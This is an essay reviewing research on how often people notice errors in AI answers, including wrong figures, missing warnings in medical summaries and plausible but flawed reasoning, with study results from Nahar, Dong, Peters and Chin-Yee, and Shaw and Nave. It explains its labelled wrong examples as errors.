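Ordinary users, unlike lawyers and reviewers, have no professional duty to check AI answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they recognize hallucinations. They recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. The survey defined hallucinations broadly, as false but plausible output, so the answers are not only about invented facts and sources.

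Of the 187 participants who used AI models, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. Among those who said they had, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and another 5% mentioned intuition and common sense.

"Poor content quality" explains little. One participant said that answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong". Inconsistency is at least a sign of error, but the participant didn't explain how they concluded that answers were "simply wrong".

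The survey also asked when people check what an AI model tells them. About 38% said they always do, 51% said they sometimes do, and 11% said they never do. The 38% figure is probably too high, since some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting AI summaries uncritically. Several of those who sometimes check said they do so when an answer seems odd. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone with this habit would probably question the microscopic bees but not the invented paper about event cameras.

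### The errors people remember

Surveys like this one have a selection problem because people can describe only the errors they noticed. One of the unsure participants said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

People can sincerely believe that fabrications are easy to spot because they can only recall the ones they noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone reads AI answers containing 100 fabrications, of which 20 are absurd and 80 look ordinary. The reader notices 18 of the absurd ones and eight of the ordinary ones, and misses the other 74. Absurd fabrications make up 69% of those the reader noticed but only 20% of the total.

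The same problem affects the finding that 68% reported experiencing hallucinations, because some of the others may have seen just as many without realizing it. Two participants apparently lost trust in AI only when the survey showed them an example, and one then began to worry about all the texts ChatGPT had summarized for them.

The documented cases leave out many fabrications that nobody has discovered and many that somebody caught in time, and we don't know which group is larger. Invented references and court decisions dominate the public record partly because they are easy to look up. Quotations are harder to check because no database contains everything a person has ever said. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a published book about AI. A program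 that checks only references would have missed them. Errors caught early can also stay out of the record, since a lawyer who discovers an invented decision before filing a brief has no reason to publicize it.

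## How often do people catch a wrong number, date or name?

No published experiment seems to measure how often people catch wrong numbers, dates or names separately from other errors. The closest figures come from two studies that varied the size of an error. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), people rejected 25% of AI answers with small errors and 48% of those with large ones. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), experts caught between 29% and 55% of wrong AI scores, depending on how far off the scores were.

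### Why small changes are hard to see

Readers have less reason to doubt a wrong number than an invented court decision, which they can also look up by name.

One of the correct answers that Nahar and colleagues used put Napoleon's height at 1.69 meters (about 5 feet 6.5 inches). Here are three wrong values for the same sentence:

| "Napoleon was … tall" | What a reader needs to know to reject it |
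|---|---|
| 16.9 meters | Roughly how tall people are |
| 2.18 meters | That Napoleon wasn't a giant |
| 1.63 meters | His height to within a few centimeters |

The first value has a misplaced decimal point and was added for this example. The other two come from the altered answers in the experiment. All three sentences are equally fluent and on topic, so readers can object only if the value itself seems implausible. Most people would probably accept 1.63 meters, and anyone who has heard that Napoleon was short may even find it more convincing than the true figure.

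Whether people catch a wrong number depends more on whether they know roughly what to expect than on the size of the error. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. One of them changed "two tons" to "20 thousand tons". The original figure was wrong by a factor of 10,000 and still got into print, presumably because nobody who checked the article knew what amount to expect. By contrast, Iwamoto and colleagues point out that if an article gave the weight of the heaviest person ever as 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms, readers could spot the mistake without knowing the record.

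AI models seem to make few gross mistakes, such as giving a wrong unit or the wrong number of digits. Iwamoto and colleagues found almost none in 620 wrong AI answers from two test collections. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and wrong names tended to be of the same type as the right ones, such as one former prime minister of Japan in place of another. Some of this pattern may be artificial, because one collection contains errors that its makers prompted a model to produce.

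Researchers who test automatic fact-checkers create similar errors on purpose. *HalluVerse25* (2025) includes examples that change a birth year from 1990 to 1995 and an employer from Microsoft to Apple. *PlainQAFact* (2025) changes 59 million infected people to 64 million. Two sentences in *InFi-Check* (2026) differ only in whether a shooting killed ten students and two teachers or two students and ten teachers. Even a reader who remembers the total of twelve deaths could miss the swap. People can also miss a wrong name when they know the right one. In the Moses illusion, people answer a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark without objecting that it was Noah.

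### Small and large errors in the same answers

Nahar and colleagues took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, avoiding polarizing or obscure topics such as politics and superstition. GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, answered each question in two or three sentences, and the team checked these genuine answers against other sources.

The team then told the model it was playing a game it could win by proving it could write hallucinated content. For a "minor" hallucination, the model had to change small details or add "an exciting twist" while keeping the answer believable. For a "major" one, it had to add "substantial and noticeable fabrications".

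In the minor version of the Napoleon answer, he was 1.63 meters tall and "notably shorter" than the average man of his era, which was supposedly why people called him the "Little Corporal". In the major version he was 2.18 meters tall and towered over other men. The model had rewritten the rest of each answer to match the new height, so readers could not catch the error by finding a contradiction.

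The participants were 419 people in the United States. Each saw 18 answers, six of each type, and never two versions of the same answer. They rated accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning unsure. For about half of them, chosen at random, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts".

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Called inaccurate, no warning | Called inaccurate, warning |
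|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9% | 8% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.3 | 3.1 | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucination | 2.6 | 2.3 | 48% | 57% |

"Called inaccurate" means a rating of 1 or 2. For the genuine answers, that share is 100% minus the published shares of "accurate" and "unsure" ratings.

People rated genuine answers as the most accurate and major hallucinations as the least, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. This order is unsurprising because the team had asked for major errors that were noticeable. Without a warning, participants called half of the answers with minor hallucinations accurate and were unsure about another quarter. They also clicked "like" on 52% of the minor hallucinations, compared with 71% of the genuine answers.

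Nahar and colleagues describe detection as "near or below chance levels". Two of the five points on their scale counted as a correct rejection, so someone choosing at random would reject 40% of hallucinations. This comparison understates how well the participants did, because someone choosing at random would also reject 40% of the genuine answers, and the participants rejected only 9%. Their rejection rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell hallucinations from genuine answers, of about 0.7 for minor hallucinations and 1.3 for major ones.

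The warning raised the detection rate by 6 percentage points for minor hallucinations and 9 for major ones, and false alarms did not increase. d′ rose to about 0.9 for minor hallucinations and 1.6 for major ones, so the warning seems to have made people slightly better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just more suspicious. But they still missed two-thirds of the minor errors, and the warning had no significant effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share".

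After the ratings, participants chose from a list of reasons why they had judged answers to be hallucinated. The most common were unverifiable claims (71%), logical errors (58%) and a lack of common sense (58%). A height of 1.63 meters is consistent with both logic and common sense, and a reader who doesn't doubt it has no reason to verify it.

The 25% covers both wrong details and embellishments, so it is not a detection rate for factual slips alone. Many of the minor hallucinations, like the Napoleon answer, were both, and some may not have been false at all. Nahar and colleagues had two AI models confirm that the altered answers did not imply the genuine answer, but an answer that merely leaves something out can pass that test. They also chose not to ask participants whether they already knew the answers, because the question would have made them think harder about accuracy, so it is unclear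 how many could have recognized the errors.

The study's answers also came from a September 2023 version of a model that is now long out of date. Nahar and colleagues expected newer models to be only slightly more convincing, because an earlier study of fake news had found little difference between larger and smaller versions of GPT-2, but that finding is weak evidence about today's models. A follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), adds web search results to the comparison, and the experiment by Dong and colleagues also measures how wrong each answer was.

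### Experts checking AI scores

EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Dong and colleagues asked 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, to score 12 videos on ten of these qualities. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and explanation for each item, rated how much they agreed with the AI, and could change their own score.

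The team had replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points off. In the instructions, the team warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention altering its scores. After discarding doubtful cases, the team analyzed 26 planted errors. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Size of the planted error | Share caught | d′ |
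|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and rejected 10% of the sound scores. The d′ values in the table combine each detection rate with that 10% false-alarm rate.

Unlike the errors in the Napoleon answers, these errors have an exact size. When the experts scored the same item without seeing the AI's score, their ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, which gives some idea of the range they would accept. An AI score that was off by two points could therefore look like an honest difference of opinion. But the experts also accepted 45% of four-point errors, where the AI gave a 5 instead of a 1 or a 1 instead of a 5.

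Dong and colleagues also separate AI scores that are too high ("false positives"), such as a 5 for visual design when the slides are unreadable, from scores that are too low ("false negatives"). The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. Experts may find undeserved praise easier to reject because they can point to the flaw that the AI overlooked. But there were only nine false positives and 17 false negatives, and one group may have contained larger errors than the other, so the difference could easily have another cause.

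Experts often disagreed with a planted score without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues rightly conclude that detecting an error does not imply revising a rating. But the experts had scored each video before seeing the AI's score, so keeping their rating was not a failure to correct an error. For example, an expert who had given the unreadable slides a 2 was right to keep that score after seeing the AI's 5.

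A score for pacing is a judgment, so these results may not apply to a wrong date or dose. The conditions also favored the experts in some ways. The team kept only errors it could verify from the video, without specialist knowledge. Dong and colleagues describe replacing the scores but don't mention rewriting the explanations, and an explanation that still fitted the original score could have revealed some errors.

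Without these advantages, people can miss a factual error, as they did with one that nobody had planted. The narration of a biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in Prophase I, an early stage of the division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before division begins, in the S phase of interphase. In the first round, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. This is a typical factual slip in an otherwise reasonable account, but a single case can't establish a rate.

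### Other tests with wrong figures

A few other recent experiments have shown people wrong figures without reporting how many noticed them. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people whose work involved data analysis ten statements about visits to an online store, four of which the team counted as wrong. One wrong statement was that the store had "over 2,000 times" as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, when the real figure was 1,844 times.

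A third of the participants saw the statements with nothing to check them against. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), they rated the wrong statements slightly higher on average (1.63) than the correct ones (1.11). However, the two averages are for different statements, which may not have been equally believable.

Law and colleagues changed the wording of only two of the four statements that counted as wrong. For the other two, they removed a step from the underlying calculation so that it no longer supported the statement. Participants who saw no calculation seem to have read these two statements in exactly the same words as people in an earlier experiment, where the statements counted as correct. The 1.63 therefore can't show how often people miss a wrong figure. Participants who could also see the computer code and its results gave the wrong statements an average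 of 0.03, close to the middle of the scale.

A review by Blanchard and colleagues describes a 2025 experiment in which Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice, some of it wrong, on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images. The researchers measured how much people relied on the advice, not whether they noticed the errors.

Newspaper corrections show real errors that got past people whose job includes checking. Of the 234 corrections that Iwamoto and colleagues analyzed, 79 concerned numbers, including 24 dates. Another 57 concerned names of people, places or organizations, and 23 involved a wrong Japanese character that sounds like the right one, most often in a person's name. Together these are about two-thirds of the total. However, people wrote these articles, and the corrections are an incomplete record, as are the known cases of invented sources.

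### Doubting an answer without finding the error

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a low rating did not always mean that the participant had found the error. Someone who gave a 2 to the Napoleon answer with the minor error might have known his real height, or might only have doubted the story about his nickname. Someone who believed that he was 1.57 meters tall could have rejected the answer because it made him too tall, and would have had even more reason to reject the genuine answer, which gave a greater height.

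Conversely, a participant who noticed the wrong height but thought the rest was sound might have chosen 4, "somewhat accurate", and the researchers would have counted the error as missed. Dong and colleagues avoided much of this confusion because each expert judgment concerned a single number, but the experts didn't have to say what the number should have been.

A stricter test would ask readers to mark the wrong number, date or name and replace it, much as Aurigemma and Panko did with spreadsheets. Vague doubt may not protect a reader. Someone who distrusts an answer about paracetamol might check the four-hour gap between doses, find it correct, and still follow the answer's wrong advice to take twelve tablets.

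## How often do people notice that a caveat or a step is missing?

No published experiment seems to show how often ordinary readers notice a missing warning in an AI answer. The closest figures involve other kinds of omissions or other kinds of readers. Park's participants reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations that lacked a step. In a small test described in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians found about half of the omissions in AI-written medical summaries.

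### Why nothing prompts the reader

A reader can miss an omission even when they know what belongs in the answer. Suppose someone with a cold knows that some cold remedies contain paracetamol, and reads an answer about paracetamol that leaves out the warning about these remedies. To notice the omission, they must think of cold remedies without a prompt from the answer, check that the warning isn't there in other words, and decide that its absence matters.

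Software also has trouble finding omissions. To find invented claims in a summary of a patient's record, a program can search the record for each claim. But Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that omissions offer "no fixed set of claims to verify", so the program has to read the whole record, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary covers each one. As a result, AI models that check medical notes are much worse at finding omissions than added or altered details, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

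### How people judge with information missing

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI assistants existed, mostly by asking people to judge products. In one experiment from *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 98 business students read a favorable description of a car that covered three of its features, such as its repair record. They then divided 100 percentage points among a list of features according to how much each would count when they judged a car.

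Some students, chosen at random, got a list of nine features that included the three from the description. The rest got a list of only those three. Both lists ended with a line for "all other attributes", which students were told to use for anything not listed.

| | Weight on the three described features | Weight on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| List of nine features | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| List of three features | 80.8% | 19.2% |

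Students who saw the shorter list put 19% on the "all other" line, but would have put about 65% there if they had kept the missing features in mind. They also liked the car better, rating it 1.65 on average on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.31 among students who saw the full list.

One explanation is that the students may have assumed anything left off the list was unimportant, since people in ordinary conversation expect a speaker to mention whatever is relevant. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because in another of their experiments students who knew a lot about bicycles gave little extra weight to the features they had just read about. Only 18 students knew that much, so this is weak evidence. The explanation hardly matters for AI answers, because a reader who trusts the assistant to have mentioned everything important will also fail to notice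 a missing warning.

People think of some things without a prompt. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues told the students to leave price out of their weights because everyone knows that price matters. A reader would probably notice that a recipe is missing the oven temperature for the same reason.

*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people spontaneously noticed missing information more often when they were judging something near rather than distant. Someone holding the packet of tablets might therefore be more likely to notice an omission than a crowd worker reading about them, although these studies were about consumer choices.

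Even people who notice a gap can draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were far too forgiving when sellers withheld relevant facts. An AI assistant usually has nothing to sell, but a reader who notices that its answer lists no side effects could make a similar mistake by assuming there are none worth listing.

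### Missing conditions, warnings and steps

A lay reader has a better chance with some omissions than with others.

| What is missing | Example | What could make a reader notice |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on a claim | "Adults can take one or two tablets at a time", without "500mg" | The claim is broad, and tablets come in different strengths |
| A warning | No mention of cold remedies | Nothing in the answer |
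| A step in an argument | "You weigh 48kg, so ask a pharmacist first", without the reason | Nothing stated connects weight with pharmacists |

The missing step should be the easiest of the three to notice, because the text includes the statements on either side of it. A reader can ask why weight matters without knowing any pharmacology. But people who fill in a missing step without thinking, as some of Park's participants may have done, can fill it in wrongly. A reader might assume the advice is about the poor health of underweight people, when it is about the dose.

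When an answer leaves out a condition, the claim is still visible. A reader who habitually asks "for whom?" or "for how long?" can notice that the claim has no such condition, but can't tell from the answer whether it needs one, since many claims are true without any.

A lay reader has almost no way to tell that a warning is missing. They may expect advice about medicines to include warnings, and an answer without any could strike them as odd. But the shortened paracetamol answer still tells people under 50kg to see a pharmacist, which meets that expectation and gives the reader no reason to suspect that a second warning is missing. This ordering is inferred from what each omission leaves on the page, and no experiment seems to have compared all three.

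Readers can sometimes detect an omission from the surrounding text. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every mention of a fact from a medical note, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An attentive reader could notice that a diagnosis rests on an examination the note never describes. An AI model that leaves a fact out from the start may produce smoother text, because nothing has to be removed afterward.

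### AI summaries of research

AI models often drop the conditions on scientific findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: describing a whole category of people instead of those in the study, putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

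One of the originals was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table paraphrases its conclusion and most of the AI version.

| Text | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original study | In young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. |
| Summary by LLaMA 3.3 | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. |

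The summary leaves out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the result for body mass index. It also adds the word "safe", which isn't in the original conclusion. Parents who hoped the drug would also help their child lose weight wouldn't learn from the summary that they were mistaken.

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from medical journals and counted how many texts contained at least one such broad conclusion. They tried a plain request for a summary and one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

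| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they tested only with the plain request, the share was 40%, twice that of the originals. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so their finding isn't very reassuring.

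The team also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for the professional newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

These results exaggerate the danger somewhat. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change of tense as a broader claim, so a summary was "generalized" if it said that coffee "does not" increase a certain kind of irregular heartbeat when the original study had found that it "did not". Few readers would act differently because of that. Peters and Chin-Yee also say that some broad conclusions are justified, but they didn't judge which ones were. The models date from early 2025 or before. Nobody showed the summaries to readers, so the results indicate how often a condition goes missing, but not how often readers notice.

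### AI-drafted medical notes

Researchers have counted omissions most carefully in medicine, where they can compare an AI draft with the patient's record or with what people said in the consultation. Many of these drafts come from AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note.

Lin and colleagues cite two earlier counts, one of patient chart summaries and one of emergency department summaries by GPT-4. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at the University of California, Davis assess notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own consultations in 2024. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 drafts. In the table, "inventions" are statements that the source doesn't support. The studies call these hallucinations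 or confabulations.

| AI-drafted documents | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 147 chart summaries | 46 | 5 |
| GPT-4 emergency department summaries | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| 356 notes of clinic visits | In 18% of notes | In 11.5% of notes |
| 50 emergency department discharge notes | 6 | 1 |

Omissions outnumber inventions in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. They tend to be less serious. In Taylor's study, physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to an omission in seven notes and to an invention in nine. One mild omission was a patient's use of supplements, and one of the worst was a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

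*For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), describes a larger study that supports the same conclusion. The study found inventions in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. Of the inventions, 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. The study's researchers had ties to a company that sells such software.

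*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI scribes most often omitted patients' worries and social circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms that patients had reported. Axios mentions a Yale study in which AI notes often left out how long symptoms had lasted.

The counts depend heavily on what a reviewer accepts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models review the possible errors in the resulting notes. The same model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of these possible errors when told to reject any doubtful case, and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that remained after the strict review, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people. Omissions are easy to dismiss because a reviewer can often say that the missing detail was unimportant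 or implied elsewhere in the note.

On the other hand, people who look for omissions without help may count too few, because a missing fact is much easier to recognize when somebody names it. Lin and colleagues built a program that suggests what a summary has left out, and used it on AI summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its ten best suggestions for each summary. On average, 5.6 of the ten were real omissions that mattered, according to at least one of the clinicians.

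### What clinicians catch when they review a draft

The physicians in Taylor's study were well placed to notice omissions. They had been in the room, they usually assessed the note within hours, and the form asked whether it omitted anything they would have included. But they could report only what they remembered, and in everyday use nobody asks about omissions. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% exactly as the scribe wrote them. Many of those notes may have been fine, since two-thirds of the ones that physicians assessed had no reported problems.

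Clinicians restore some of what AI drafts leave out. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 patient visits. For example, clinicians changed "cramping" to "cramping at night" and "due to" to "likely due to". Only 4.1% of the 713 edits changed how certain a statement sounded. This could mean that the drafts seldom sounded too certain or that clinicians seldom noticed when they did. The comparison also can't reveal omissions that nobody repaired, because those are missing from both versions.

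To measure how often people notice omissions, researchers need to know what was left out. The test by Bedi and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. In 75 reviews, three clinicians had the original text beside the AI summary, and without assistance they found 50.4% of the omissions. Bedi and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with three reviewers the figure could easily be quite different for other clinicians. The clinicians also had the full list of facts in front of them, which someone reading a chatbot's answer does not.

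Some evidence suggests that omissions are not especially hard for people to notice. Fox and colleagues, in their paper on AI checkers, cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI drafts with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They conclude that the gap between the two is a weakness of AI checkers rather than of reviewing in general. That goes too far, because Park's participants showed a large gap. A likelier explanation is that physicians can compare a draft with what they know it should contain, while most people who ask a chatbot about a medical problem lack that knowledge.

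Invented details can be easier to remove when the clinician knows what happened. The one invention in the audit of discharge notes described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) write in *From authoring to editing* that no study has measured whether physicians in training catch errors in AI-drafted notes.

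### When is an omission an error?

All answers leave things out, and readers often want them to. An answer about paracetamol that listed every side effect and interaction would be as long as the package leaflet, and people ask chatbots partly to avoid reading it.

Human writers leave things out too. Of 36 emergency department discharge notes that physicians wrote by hand, 21 lacked the same details that auditors had counted as omissions in the AI drafts. The researchers took this as a sign that the details didn't matter much, though the physicians could also have forgotten them. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with the transcripts, and every note differed in some way that mattered. In the one collection they break down, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. According to O'Kane and colleagues, AI is less likely than clinicians to omit information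 in direct comparisons. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less.

So the number of missing details is a poor measure of how misleading an answer is. A better test is whether the reader would decide differently if the missing part were there. The warning about cold remedies clearly matters by this test, because someone with a cold would put the sachets back in the cupboard after reading it. The change from "did not" to "does not" in the coffee summary wouldn't affect a reader's decision. The 26 weeks missing from the dulaglutide summary would matter to a family thinking about years of treatment, but hardly at all to a student who wants to know what the drug is for.

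This test is narrower than the ones researchers have used. Taylor asked physicians whether the draft lacked anything they would have included, which covers matters of taste. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) tells an AI checker to "find the smallest omission" that could cause even a very low level of harm, a standard that hardly any short answer about health would meet.

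Judging what would change a decision is still difficult. In the work by Bedi and colleagues, two clinicians who marked omissions in the same documents agreed fairly well, scoring 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for consultations on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models hardly agreed about which details were important until they had a written rubric to follow.

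Researchers could run the test as an experiment instead of relying on opinion. They would give one group the full answer and another the shortened one, then ask both what they would do. If the two groups made the same decisions, the omission was harmless for those readers. This would measure the harm without asking anyone to notice the omission, but the participants would need to include people the omission could affect. The shortened paracetamol answer would look safe if it were tested only on healthy people with no cold remedies in the house.

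## How often do people notice reasoning that sounds right but is wrong?

People usually accept a wrong answer when an AI supports it with a plausible argument. Shaw and Nave (2026) report in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that participants who asked a chatbot for help with reasoning puzzles followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* that crowd workers who checked facts with ChatGPT's help accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. Nobody in these experiments had to say which step of an argument failed, so the figures don't measure how often people detect flawed reasoning.

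### True steps, wrong conclusion

A reader checking an argument has to verify its facts and also ask whether each statement supports the next, because the conclusion can be wrong even if all the facts are true.

A well-known puzzle shows how this happens. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Here is a fluent wrong answer, written for this example:

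> WRONG: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 leaves $0.10, so the ball costs $0.10.

The first three sentences are true, so a reader who checks them one by one will find no error. The mistake is in the step introduced by "therefore". The ten cents left after the subtraction must cover both the ball and the rest of the bat's price, which equals the price of the ball. If the ball costs *b*, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10 and the ball costs $0.05.

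A reader can also reject the answer without finding the bad step. If the ball cost $0.10, the bat would cost $1.10, and together they would cost $1.20 instead of $1.10.

This check is easy to do badly. Someone who imagines a $1.00 bat and a $0.10 ball gets the right total and may stop there, although the prices differ by only $0.90 instead of the required $1.00. The puzzle had the third-highest error rate of the seven reasoning questions in the survey *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

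### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave used seven similar puzzles, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In their first experiment, 359 people at a university laboratory typed in their answers. 121 of them worked alone, and the other 238 could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, that appeared next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It presented the wrong answers confidently.

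| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the correct answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. But they measured reliance, so their data don't show whether someone studied the explanation and found it convincing or copied the number without reading it.

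Some participants would also have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. People who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although participants asked for it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points when they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So out of 100 wrong answers from the chatbot, participants followed about 80, but only about 27 of the 100 replaced an answer that would have been correct. The assumption seems reasonable, because in the second experiment people who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without one.

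The chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with access to it rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy.

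The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice (72.3%) at least as often as correct advice (67.4%).

### Rewards and feedback

The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
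|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the chatbot's correct answer | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given rewards and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the correct ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, d′, which measures this ability, rises from about 0.3 to 1.2.

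The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. The feedback also told people that the chatbot was unreliable, which gave them a good reason to solve the puzzles themselves, and they could do that without finding the flaw in an explanation.

The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. Without rewards or feedback, the share of puzzles people solved was 12 percentage points lower when the chatbot was set to be wrong than when they had no chatbot. With rewards and feedback, it was 19 points lower. People had become better at the puzzles, but wrong advice still lowered their success rate by at least as much as before. These differences are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

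Shaw and Nave also combined the results of all three experiments. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, gave the correct answer 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Some people who gave a different wrong answer may have noticed that the chatbot's explanation was faulty but been unable to correct it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to.

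### Wrong explanations in fact-checking

Si and colleagues tested claims about the world. Most participants could not judge these from the text or from memory, whereas a numerical puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. The claims came from a game in which people write true and false statements based on Wikipedia and try to fool other players. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons.

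The team gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and asked it to explain in a short paragraph whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The team divided the 80 participants into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true.

| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
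|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An argument for each side | 73% | 56% |

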